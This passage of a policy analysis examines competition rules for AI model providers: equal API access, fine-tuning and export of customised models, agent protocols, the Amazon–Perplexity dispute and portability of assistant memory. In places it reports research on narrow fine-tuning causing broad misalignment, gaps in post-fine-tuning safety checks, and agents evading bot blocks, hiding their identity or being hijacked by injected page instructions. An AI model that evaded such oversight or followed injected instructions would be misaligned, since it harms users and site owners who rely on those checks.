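The price per request can also be misleading. A model that is 20% cheaper per request saves nothing if it needs 25% more attempts to do the same job. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value, not price* (2026) similarly argues, about the price war of mid-2026, that a cheaper model can cost more per finished task once a buyer counts the human time spent on each failure.

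A better reason for a common format is that it protects customers when a model becomes unavailable. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* recounts that in June 2026 the US government restricted exports of two Claude models, and Anthropic responded by disabling Claude Fable 5 for every user. An equal-treatment rule would not have helped, since Anthropic treated all its customers alike. Customers who could quickly send their requests to another model were better protected.

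### How often customers switch

Few companies leave their provider. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, 11% of respondents had changed providers in the previous year (BigDATAwire, 2025). The venture capital firm a16z also found that switching costs were rising (*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*).

But companies can use a second provider without leaving the first. The a16z report cites data on about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both. The figures include ready-made products as well as APIs, so some of these companies may not have been able to send the same work to either provider. For example, a company might use ChatGPT for its office staff and Claude for its programmers, and be unable to swap them.

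Organisations that do switch models seem to care about more than price. In Menlo's 2024 survey, quoted by Willison (2024), 46% cited security and safety as a reason for switching, 44% cited price and 42% cited performance. A common format would not directly improve any of these, but it would make it easier to try a new model and see how it performs.

### Does the market need a mandate?

Market shares have changed too quickly for any provider to look secure. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of the corporate market fell from 50% in 2023 to 34% in 2024 and 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 24% and then 40%. These figures rest on small surveys. For example, Tully, Das and colleagues (2025) questioned just over 150 technical leaders for *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. In the a16z survey, OpenAI still had about 56% of spending, but Anthropic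 and Google were gaining at its expense.

Market growth probably explains how shares could change so quickly when few customers switched. Spending on model access more than doubled in about six months, from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion, so a provider could lose half its share without losing many customers. Providers were competing hard for new projects, but this is little evidence of whether a company that had already built its product could leave its provider.

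The market is also smaller than advocates of neutrality suggest. Ramzanali and Rajan put 2025 spending on model access at $37 billion, but Menlo Ventures (2025) used that figure for all corporate spending on generative AI, about half of which went to applications.

Prices have fallen even faster than shares have moved. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, or about 19% a month. At that rate, one month's price decline would nearly match the 20% discount in the illustrative switch, and the firm might get it from its existing provider. The estimate is for a fixed level of capability, so a coding company whose users always demand the newest model may still see its bill rise.

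Open-weight models are only some months behind closed ones, which limits what closed providers can charge. According to Brookings, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5 was close to US models at coding and cost much less. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, has estimated an 80% chance that a startup seeking the firm's money uses a Chinese open model. However, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) say in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that nearly all the startups in one 2025 group at the incubator Y Combinator depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Both descriptions could be right if startups use an open model for routine work and a closed one for the hardest tasks.

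This evidence makes it hard to justify a mandate as a remedy for high prices. The better arguments for a mandate concern customers that have already committed to a provider.

### Short-lived power over customers

Ramzanali and Rajan argue that rapid changes in which provider leads may produce a "serial monopoly", in which one provider after another dominates for a few months at a time. A coding startup that lacks the best model during those months may lose its users to competitors that have it, and may run out of money before another provider releases a better one.

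The argument holds only if the leading model is much better than the next one, at least for some customers. Brookings doubts that it usually is. It points out that a refusal can destroy a rival only if the rival has no alternative, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had strong coding models in early 2026. Windsurf's experience partly supports each side, since it had Gemini to offer its users but some of them left anyway.

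The providers may also all refuse access at once. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product, and Brookings interprets this as covering applications as well as models. Google and OpenAI have narrower terms that forbid developing competing models. If each provider sells a coding agent and has reason to hinder outside ones, having three possible suppliers protects a startup less than it seems to.

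Providers increasingly compete with their customers. Anthropic followed Claude Code with tools for legal and financial work in February 2026, and shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell software to those professions, fell significantly. OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, a legal startup that uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI has a financial reason to favor Harvey over other legal startups. Ramzanali and Rajan don't show that it has done so.

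None of this justifies keeping providers out of applications. Brookings opposes such a ban because providers bring skills and resources that benefit users. Xu and colleagues found in their economic model that combining a developer and an application maker can leave consumers better off if experience with one model is valuable enough. Consumers can be worse off when that experience matters less, because the combined company gives up the chance to use a rival model that is cheaper to adapt.

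### Sharing scarce capacity

Equal treatment is simple only when there is enough computing power for everyone, because otherwise serving one customer means making another wait. Gergely reports in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned for 10-fold growth and seen something more like 80-fold.

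A regulator could order the provider to reduce every customer's allowance by the same percentage. Compliance would be easy to check, but the cut would treat a hospital's software the same as a joke generator and reward anyone who had inflated their demand beforehand. The provider could instead sell guaranteed capacity at a higher price, which the neutrality draft allows within limits. Larger companies would buy most of this capacity, and the small startups the law was meant to help might still be cut off first.

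A provider's own use of its chips is harder to deal with. The draft treats a provider's applications as customers, so Claude Code would have to share in a shortage. But the same chips can also train the next model, and the draft doesn't count training as a customer. A provider could reduce service equally for everyone, including its own coding agent, and use the freed chips for research.

### Detecting worse service

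A provider can also keep a customer but give it worse service than its own application. This is easy to see when the difference is in release dates, as it would be if Claude Code got a new model in May and an outside coding agent got it in August. The conduct rule explicitly covers access to model versions, so it would also have applied when OpenAI withheld Astra from Cursor. Customers can also track the speed, error messages and usage limits they get, but they can't see what the provider's own application gets.

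A drop in the quality of answers is much harder to prove. The same model can answer the same question differently each time, so a few bad results mean little. If an application's success rate on test tasks fell from 80% to 77%, detecting the difference reliably at the usual standards of statistical confidence would take nearly 3,000 tasks before the change and as many after it. The customer would then have to show that the provider had caused the change on purpose.

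In spring 2026 programmers accused Anthropic of quietly making Claude Code worse. Gergely thought capacity shortages might be responsible, and noted that a weaker product would conveniently have reduced demand for computing power. This remained a suspicion. Claude Code is also Anthropic's own application, so even a real decline wouldn't have shown that Anthropic was favouring itself.

The neutrality draft requires providers to publish their policies on service quality, but not measurements of the service each customer group receives. A stronger version would make providers record speed, failures and model versions for their own applications and outside ones, and let an auditor compare the two. This comparison would expose most throttling without requiring the regulator to judge the quality of every answer.

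### Setting a price for rivals

An equal-treatment rule still raises questions about price. Suppose a provider sells its own coding agent for €20 a month, while an outside company would have to pay €25 in API charges to do the same work for one user. The outside company can't compete, even though every API customer pays the same rate. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. The conduct rule covers what the provider charges its own products, so it could apply here, but someone would have to calculate the internal charge for the coding agent's use of the model.

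Regulated supply would require calculating a fair price for everyone. Training a model costs far more than running it for one more request. If the regulator set the price close to the running cost, the provider could never recover its training costs. A fair price would have to cover training, including unsuccessful attempts, and a return for the risk. It would also have to reflect shortages of capacity, since a rival's request may displace one from a customer willing to pay more.

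A regulated price for API access would probably be out of date by the time the regulator had worked it out. If costs fell as fast as Epoch AI estimates that prices do, a price that was correct in January would be about 3.6 times too high by July. The provider could also release a new model that did the same work with fewer tokens, the short pieces of text that providers usually charge for. The regulator would then have to decide whether the model was a new product or the old one at a new price.

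Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, include rate regulation among the tools for AI, along with non-discrimination and open access. They argue that the industry's basic structure is stable even though its products change quickly, and that rules set in advance work better than lawsuits afterwards. Their point about structure is persuasive, because a few companies still control the leading models and increasingly sell applications too. This structure supports an equal-treatment rule, which doesn't require knowing the right price. The case for rate regulation is much weaker, because the right price depends on products that keep changing.

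Low regulated prices could also discourage investment. Brookings cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products would need $650 billion a year in revenue to earn investors a 10% return on projected spending of $5 trillion. Equal treatment would reduce providers' profits from applications only to the extent that those profits came from handicapping competitors. Application makers might also invest more if they knew their supplier couldn't suddenly cut off their access.

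A duty to make switching easier can also raise prices. Xu and colleagues studied a simplified market with one established developer, one application maker and a new developer that arrives later. The established developer may charge little at first so that the application maker gains experience with its model and stays. If a law makes the established developer publish everything that helps customers adapt models, the new developer becomes so attractive that the established one cannot keep the application maker. The established developer then raises its price while it still has the customer, and consumers can end up worse off.

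That result comes from a mathematical model of a full-openness law, which goes much further than a shared request format. It also depends on experience being hard to transfer, and the harm could disappear if the application maker could take its experience along. A shared format alone therefore seems to pose little danger, because it removes a minor obstacle to switching and leaves in place most of what ties the customer to its AI model.

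### Who could enter

Application makers can usually buy API access with just a credit card. They run into difficulty later, when a provider copies their product, restricts their access or objects to their new owner. An equal-treatment rule with a proper notice period would make these companies safer to build and invest in. It might also make them easier to sell, since a buyer such as OpenAI would worry less about the product losing its main model soon after the deal was announced.

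For a company that wants to develop its own frontier model, the main constraint is access to advanced chips, according to a June analysis by IDC (2026). Even Apple, which could afford to build a frontier model, chose to use Google's. An equal right to buy access to Claude or GPT wouldn't help a new developer get chips. A common request format would help a little once the developer had a model, because potential customers could try the model without rewriting their software.

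Regulated supply might even make it harder for new model developers to enter the market. A new European developer would need early customers willing to accept an imperfect model in return for a low price or local support. If the law gave those customers the best American models at a low regulated price, fewer of them would choose the new developer's model.

Cursor entered the model market by another route. It built a large business on other companies' models, and in July 2026 it released Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceX's AI division. SpaceX had the chips, and Cursor knew what programmers wanted from a model. Guaranteed access to existing models could help more application makers grow large enough to do the same. But the prospect of new competitors also gives providers a stronger motive to refuse them access, especially if they might train on the outputs they buy.

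## Mandated fine-tuning access and moving a customised model

Few companies can help train a frontier model, as Cursor did, but many more could fine-tune an existing one. The contract-drafting startup, for example, could fine-tune a model on its lawyers' past edits so that the model wrote clauses in their style without pages of instructions. The product would improve, but the startup would then depend on a model it couldn't take to another provider. A law that guaranteed access to fine-tuning could therefore make it harder for companies to switch providers.

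### What the customer supplies and gets back

The customer prepares examples, each pairing a request with the answer it wants. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. The startup might use 50 awkward clauses and its lawyers' corrected versions. It sets aside other examples as a test set, chooses a base model and uploads the training file.

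The provider then adjusts the model's weights so that answers like those in the examples become more likely, which takes minutes or hours. OpenAI keeps the finished model, along with saved versions from the last three passes through the data in case the final version has memorised the examples. The customer receives measurements of the training and a model ID, a name to use in its API requests, but never the weights.

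Customers can also use reinforcement fine-tuning, in which they supply tasks and a way of scoring the answers, such as a program that checks whether generated code runs. The model tries several answers to each task, and the training favours those that score well. According to Google Cloud, this often needs only a few dozen to a few hundred tasks.

Good instructions and search tools can make fine-tuning unnecessary, but not always. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of C3 AI, a business software company whose in-house Type System doesn't appear in public training data. Models that could only look up information about the Type System passed 11% of the company's coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised this to around 60%, but each answer took about two minutes.

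### Why the customised model can't move

A layer of a model is roughly a large table of numbers, W. Many fine-tuning services leave W unchanged and train a small correction to it, called an adapter. In the low-rank method that Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes, the adapter is the product of two much smaller tables, B and A, so the customised layer uses W + BA. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. If B is 8,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,000, the adapter contains 256,000 numbers, 0.4% as many.

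The adapter works only as a change to that particular W. Another company's model has different numbers in its tables, and often tables of a different size, so the adapter would produce nonsense or not fit at all. The same problem arises with the original provider's next model. Full fine-tuning changes W itself, so the customised model contains the provider's whole product.

The startup can move its training examples and tests to another provider, perhaps in a different format, then train and test again. It may also need new examples to correct the new model's mistakes.

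Customers may have to do this work even if they want to stay. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base models, and it will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. One customer asked in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, whether they would have "wasted money and compute". A Google customer with a Korean document-editing service was worried about the end of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a reply to Austin's *Request* on Google's forum, the customer expected a "painful process" of moving to other platforms unless Google offered fine-tuning for a newer model.

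### Which models customers can fine-tune

As of early December 2026, none of the three largest providers publicly offered fine-tuning of its strongest model. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May, dropped inactive ones in July, and will accept no new training jobs after 6 January 2027.

Google still offers fine-tuning, but for smaller models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced it for several Gemini 3 Flash models in October and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the same two months without announcing fine-tuning for any of them. Customers can train in the US or the EU, and may pay a premium to run the fine-tuned model on reserved capacity.

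Anthropic has offered the least fine-tuning access. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude, and the service covered only Anthropic's smallest model. Anthropic retired that model in April 2026, according to the tracking page *Claude Haiku 3*.

Open-weight models are much easier to customise. AWS offers reinforcement fine-tuning for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab lets customers write their own training procedure while it runs the hardware (*One Year of Tinker*, 2026). Together AI promises "custom models you own" (*Together Post-Training*). According to Lorica, Thomson Reuters first fine-tuned commercial models but now starts from an open-weight model and trains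 it in several stages on its own data.

Customers can therefore already customise a model and keep the result if they accept one some months behind the best closed models. A mandate would mainly help customers that need the most capable models.

### Three possible duties

Lawmakers could require providers to offer fine-tuning on equal terms, to export the customer's data and test sets, or to hand over model parameters. Handing over parameters could mean releasing only the adapter or the whole customised model, which are two very different demands.

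| Duty | Switching | Entry | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer fine-tuning on equal terms | Harder, because customers invest more in one model | Helps application makers | Computing power, safety tests and upkeep of old models |
| Export data and test sets | Somewhat easier | Helps new model developers a little | Low |
| Hand over the adapter | Little change without the base model | Little change | Low, though it reveals some of the model's design |
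| Hand over the whole model | The customer no longer needs the provider | Gives rivals a frontier model without the cost of training one | Potentially most of the model's commercial value |

An equal-terms duty wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from closing its fine-tuning service, because from January no customer will have access to it. The duty would require more only if the provider's own product teams counted as customers. A developer that trains a special version of its model for its own coding agent might then have to let outside coding companies train versions for theirs. The developer would reply that this is product development, not a service it sells, and a court could well agree unless the law was explicit.

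A more useful rule for existing customers might require the provider to keep a base model running for a fixed period after last selling fine-tuning on it. This would take up chips that newer models could use. But OpenAI already says that some developers may get dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, so the rule seems feasible at a price.

The export duty would matter less for the examples customers uploaded, which they normally have, than for material that builds up on the provider's system, such as stored requests and answers, scoring rules and test results. OpenAI was due to close its testing platform on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move to another tool, Promptfoo. Xu and colleagues also note that companies may be able to reuse parts of their data preparation and testing with a new model.

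But a customer may not be free to use everything it exports. OpenAI suggests in its guide using a large model's best answers to train a smaller one, which is a form of distillation. If the startup used those answers to train another company's model, OpenAI might object under its ban on developing competing models. It is debatable whether a contract-drafting model competes with GPT, and a small startup won't want to litigate the question. An export duty should therefore specify what customers may do with the answers. If it allowed any use, a rival developer could collect a frontier model's outputs through a cooperating customer. Lawmakers could limit the right to training a model for the customer's own application, though the old provider would find it hard to check compliance.

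### Handing over parameters

If gatekeepers had to share model parameters, as some respondents to the DMA review proposed, a startup with a customised model might no longer depend on its provider. It could rent hardware anywhere and keep the model as long as it liked.

But the objection that compulsory sharing discourages investment is strongest here. A developer could also avoid the duty by refusing to offer fine-tuning, as most already do for their best models. To prevent that, the law would have to compel developers both to offer fine-tuning and to give away the resulting model.

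A narrower option, for models that run on more than one cloud, is for the old cloud company to send the adapter directly to the new one, which already hosts the same base model. The customer would never hold any parameters. Google Cloud already lets customers copy fine-tuned Gemini 3 models from one of its regions to its global service. A transfer between companies would need agreed formats and the developer's cooperation. It would help the startup leave its cloud company but not the model's developer.

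Retired models are another possible exception. Once open-weight models have overtaken a closed model, exporting it adds less to what criminals can already do. But the export could still expose trade secrets that the developer uses in newer models.

### How further training affects safeguards

A model refuses dangerous requests largely because its developer trained it to, and further training can weaken that behaviour even if the customer means no harm. Thomson Reuters saw a more general version of this problem when it fine-tuned commercial models, which improved at its chosen tasks but got worse at others.

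*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, describes an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on one narrow kind of flawed work. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, whereas the original model gave almost none. The researchers chose the questions to reveal such behaviour, so the figure doesn't predict how often an ordinary customer's model would misbehave. But the result does show that a customer's training data can affect a model far outside the subject of that data.

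Providers can check for this at three points, starting with the data. Microsoft automatically screens uploaded examples for categories such as violence and self-harm. If harmful content exceeds a set severity level, the training job fails and the customer is told which categories caused the failure. The screening catches openly harmful examples, but it would be less likely to catch flawed work that contains no violent or hateful text. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the provider also has to know what the scoring rule rewards, because the rule can be bad even when the tasks look harmless.

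The second check tests the finished model, regardless of its training data. OpenAI tests each model in 13 categories, including threats, instructions for illegal acts and sexual content involving minors. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category needs work. Customers need this information to fix honest mistakes, but it also gives a dishonest customer some help in passing on the next attempt. No published category is specifically for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which are among the main worries about frontier models, though the category for illegal acts may cover some of this. Microsoft also tests finished models before customers can use them.

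No test covers every request, so the third check takes place while the customised model is in use. The provider still runs the model and can add filters that the customer's training can't change. It can also retest the model when researchers discover a new weakness, and switch it off if necessary. These controls work less well where a cloud company hosts the model and the developer can't see the requests.

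Exporting the parameters would end this third check. The provider could test the model on the day of the transfer, but the recipient could retrain it the next day and remove any filters. A contract could forbid this, but the provider could not reliably detect a breach. If someone stole the files from an honest customer, nobody could revoke the copies. An equal-terms duty is much easier to combine with oversight, if the law accepts that giving every customer the same safety tests is equal treatment.

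### When the AI Act makes a customer a provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. A customer that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the indicative threshold for this at more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Customers usually don't know that figure for a closed model. In that case, the guidelines use a third of the Act's thresholds, which for the most capable class of models is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on a million tokens would therefore take the startup about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a five-millionth of the threshold.

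A company that did exceed the threshold would have to document its changes and the new training data, but not the whole original model. If the original was in the most capable class, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", the company would also have to assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. Under a separate rule, a company that turns a general AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by adapting it to screen job applicants, becomes the provider of that system, however much computing power it used.

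These rules leave a gap because weakening a model's safeguards takes very little computing power. While the original provider keeps the model, it can fill the gap with its own checks. If a law forced it to export the parameters, it couldn't supervise the recipient, who would normally have no duties under the rules on general-purpose models.

Lowering the threshold would cover far too many companies. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, and most of their makers could not run a serious safety programme. It would be better to apply the rule when a modification materially weakens the model's safeguards, which would require tests before and after. Honest companies could run these tests, perhaps with the original developer's help, but a criminal with a copy of the parameters would ignore the rule, and the authorities might learn of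 the change only after it had caused harm.

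## Agent interfaces, shared protocols and the portability of user history

A model by itself only produces text. To save a draft in a law firm's files or buy something from an online shop, it needs an agent interface, a connection that lets it read data from other software or take actions in it. The company that runs the file storage or the shop usually decides whether to allow that connection, so a mandate on agent interfaces would bind companies such as Amazon at least as much as companies such as OpenAI.

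### Buying a pair of shoes

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to buy running shoes in size 43 for less than €100. The company that offers the assistant, its operator, may have built it on another company's model.

If the shop has a published interface (API) for outside software, the operator can register with the shop and get a key. The man logs in on the shop's page and approves the connection. The shop then issues a token, a digital pass that might let the assistant place orders but not change his address. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) points out that OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for this, lets people give an application access without sharing their passwords. The assistant searches, receives products and prices as structured data, and places the order. The shop knows which company's software ordered the shoes and for which customer, and it can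 cancel the token if something goes wrong. The shop and the operator each keep a log.

But every shop's API is different. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives them a common interface. The shop runs a program called an MCP server, which lists tools such as "search products" and "place order" and describes in plain language what each tool does and what information it needs. The model picks a tool and fills in the details, and the assistant sends the request to the server. A well-designed assistant asks the man to confirm before it pays. He still authorises access by logging in, and the shop can still tell who he is. But if an outside company runs the server instead, the shop may see only that company's software, and part of the record will be in that company's logs.

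With Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025, the assistant can hand the task to another agent. The shop publishes a description of what its own agent can do, and the man's assistant asks that agent for shoes. The shop knows it is dealing with an agent and gets more influence over the choice, because the assistant may never see the shoes that the shop's agent left out. Each side can keep the messages, but neither has a record of how the other reached its decisions.

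The assistant can also use the shop's website as a person would, which needs no cooperation from the shop. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser called Comet that works this way. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Comet runs on the user's own computer, and its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for moving around the site. The man's authority comes from the account he has already logged in to. Unless Comet identifies itself, the shop sees an ordinary browser, and its records show the man buying the shoes himself.

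### How the protocols spread

If ten assistants each needed a separate connector for each of 1,000 tools, developers would have to write 10,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, they would need 1,010, one for each assistant and one for each tool.

This saving was enough to spread MCP without any legal duty. A year after its release, there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, and competing products such as ChatGPT and Gemini supported it, according to *Donating the Model Context Protocol and Establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, a summary of an Anthropic announcement. By contrast, the DMA's messaging duty had connected only two small services to WhatsApp after two years. Incentives probably explain the difference. Toolmakers that adopt MCP reach more customers and assistants that adopt it can do more, while WhatsApp gains little by connecting to a competitor.

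Anthropic no longer owns the protocol. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation (2025), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation to oversee MCP and two other projects, from OpenAI and the payments company Block. Its top-tier members include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nalley (2026), who chairs the foundation's governing board and works for Amazon Web Services, reported in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that another 97 companies had joined by February 2026. MCP Directory's *MCP Foundation 2026* notes that the specification moved to the foundation but MCP's maintainers still make decisions the same way. Google has also handed A2A to the Linux Foundation.

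Marro and Torr worry that protocols that began inside single companies could still fragment or lock users in to those companies, and they recommend software that translates between protocols. These risks seem modest, since anyone can read and copy the specifications. The bigger limitation is that no company has to let agents connect. A shop can decline to run an MCP server, or run one that admits only the assistants it chooses. Amazon, for example, helps govern the leading agent protocol through its cloud business but keeps outside agents out of its shop.

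### The walled-gardens argument

Marro and Torr think that a refusal like Amazon's will soon matter much less. They argue that "walled gardens" (services that keep users in by making it hard to connect anything else) have relied on two barriers, and that AI agents remove both.

Connecting two systems used to be expensive because engineers had to match their data fields, write code to convert between them and repair it after every update. A model can now read descriptions of both systems and write the code itself. Where a platform offers no API, an agent can use the website instead, and unlike older automation software it can cope when a button moves. A platform therefore gains little by closing its API. People could use several services at once, or leave one without losing their data or contacts. The two researchers support laws like the DMA but consider them slow and narrow, and they see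 agents as a way to get much of the benefit while lawmakers catch up.

Their main evidence is WebArena, which tests agents on website tasks. The best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%, and agents have very likely improved since. But WebArena uses researcher-run copies of websites, which don't block agents. The scores show that an agent can navigate an online shop, which is only part of what the argument needs.

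Many websites try to keep automated visitors out. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, has a tool that leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages. Marro and Torr reply that agents are getting better at CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from machines. They also mention AkiraBot, a program that used OpenAI's technology to write spam, got past CAPTCHAs and posted on more than 80,000 websites. This example supports their technical claim, but it also explains why website owners resist, since a site that can't keep out a helpful agent probably can't keep out a spammer either.

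They also concede that an agent may misread a page and corrupt data without anyone noticing, and that a malicious page can trick it into giving away passwords. Lock-in could return with the agents themselves, if a few become so popular that shops have to accept their terms.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is the best test of the argument so far. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use an identifying "user-agent string", a line of text that a browser sends to each website. The string would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's assistant.

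Amazon tried to block Perplexity's Comet agent with a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. Perplexity released a version that got around it within 24 hours, according to Amazon's complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. If one of the world's largest retailers could keep an agent out for only a day, the two researchers are probably right about what agents can do.

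Amazon then sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop using the assistant in Amazon customers' accounts. The appeals court paused that order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. It threw the order out on 4 August.

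The appeals court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. The hacking law applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges decided that the assistant is a tool and that the user, whose browser requests the pages, is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions, but on the evidence before the court they never contacted Amazon's servers directly. A company that runs its agent's browser in its own data centre might therefore lose the same case.

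The ruling is narrow in other ways. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and that it noted Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments added to the article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves users. If the shopper is the one accessing the site, Amazon might bring claims against the shopper. More likely, it would close the shopper's account, and that risk would be enough to put many people off using an agent.

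Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. It had also just blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta, a company that had shut other companies' assistants out of WhatsApp. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) explains that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse keeps what users share in secure storage and can't see their passwords. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too.

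Amazon compares these agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This is a good argument for a small shop that doesn't want strangers' software placing orders, but a weaker one for Amazon, because its refusal also applies to the many separate businesses that sell on its marketplace, some of which would welcome the orders. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Shoppers may lose something useful that way, but Amazon also loses influence over what they buy, and it has its own web agent, Nova Act.

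The case suggests that agents can get into a closed service but can't make that access dependable. A startup can't promise customers that its assistant will still work on Amazon next month, and few startups could afford the lawsuit. The dispute also gives operators a reason to disguise their agents as human users, because an agent that identifies itself is easy to block and its operator then loses customers to less honest competitors. This harms oversight as well as competition, since a shop can't report a misbehaving agent it hasn't detected.

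The DMA does little about this, because its main interoperability duty doesn't cover marketplaces such as Amazon's. Under the data portability duty, the man could authorise an assistant to collect his past Amazon orders, but that duty wouldn't require Amazon to accept a new order from the assistant.

### What an assistant remembers

After a year of running errands, a user's AI assistant may have stored his shoe size, his children's names and his dislike of phone calls. If he switched to a competitor's assistant, he would have to supply these details again or put up with mistakes until it had collected them. The DMA High-Level Group considers data from users' interactions key to competition in AI.

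The text of past conversations is the easiest part of a user's history to move. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users download theirs, Anthropic does the same for Claude, and Google offers Gemini records through Takeout, its general export service. Each company uses its own file format, but this is no longer a serious obstacle because a model can read almost any of them.

The notes an assistant makes about its user are more useful to a new assistant than thousands of pages of old chat. Since late 2025, Anthropic has let users bring these notes into Claude by asking the old assistant to write out what it remembers and pasting the answer into Claude. This needs no agreement between the companies, so it is a small example of the interoperability that Marro and Torr predict. But the old assistant may leave out or invent details, and the user may have no complete list to check against.

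EU law gives users a partial right to take their history from one assistant to another. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can receive the personal data they have provided in a common machine-readable format, or have it sent directly to another company where that is technically feasible. Data protection regulators interpret this as including records of what someone did, but not conclusions the company drew. A user therefore has a right to the message in which he gave his shoe size, but perhaps not to a note that he seems to be careful with money. The DMA's portability duty doesn't yet bind ChatGPT, and the Data Act's switching rules may not cover chatbots. None of these laws requires the new assistant to accept the file or use it well.

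Users who switch assistants have to approve connections to their email, calendar and shops again, because each connection depends on a token issued to the old operator. This is a nuisance but a sensible one, since anyone who stole a file containing working tokens could use them to get into the accounts. The new model may also interpret users' preferences differently. Told to "keep it short", one assistant might write three sentences and another three words.

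Importing a user's history has its own risks. An instruction hidden in an old conversation could become a permanent memory in the new assistant. The file may also contain a friend's medical news, which the friend never agreed to send to a second company.

### Which duty would matter most

A company launching a new assistant would benefit most from a duty that opened large services to agents. A startup can buy access to a good model and adopt MCP for free, but it can't build another Amazon. The duty could apply only to gatekeepers, so small shops could still refuse agents. In return, the rules could require an agent to identify itself, prove that the customer had authorised it and use the gatekeeper's API instead of the website. The gatekeeper could refuse the agent only for a security reason that an outsider could check. Operators would then gain more by identifying their agents than by hiding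 them.

Such a duty would cost gatekeepers more than most existing DMA duties. Agents use server capacity without looking at advertising, and may compare a thousand products to buy one. Marro and Torr accept that agents should respect the same fees and rate limits as other software, so free access would be hard to justify. The duty would also help large companies at least as much as startups, because Meta, Google and OpenAI all want their assistants to shop on Amazon. An API for placing orders would also make hijacked customer accounts easier to exploit.

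A duty to open assistants to outside tools would add much less at present, because the main assistants already support MCP. The duty could become important if people came to rely on a few assistants to find shops. An operator might then have its assistant recommend shops that paid the operator, or block tools that competed with its own. The DMA's interoperability duty could already address some of this if the Commission designated such an assistant.

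Making user history portable does less to help new entrants, but it is cheap to implement and directly makes switching easier. It also becomes more important if the other duties succeed. Once an assistant can shop, book and pay almost anywhere, it collects far more information about its user, and leaving it becomes harder. If lawmakers opened Amazon to agents without making assistants' memories portable, users could become locked in to their assistant instead of to Amazon. A useful rule would go further than the GDPR by covering the assistant's own notes as well as the conversations.

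### When an agent does harm

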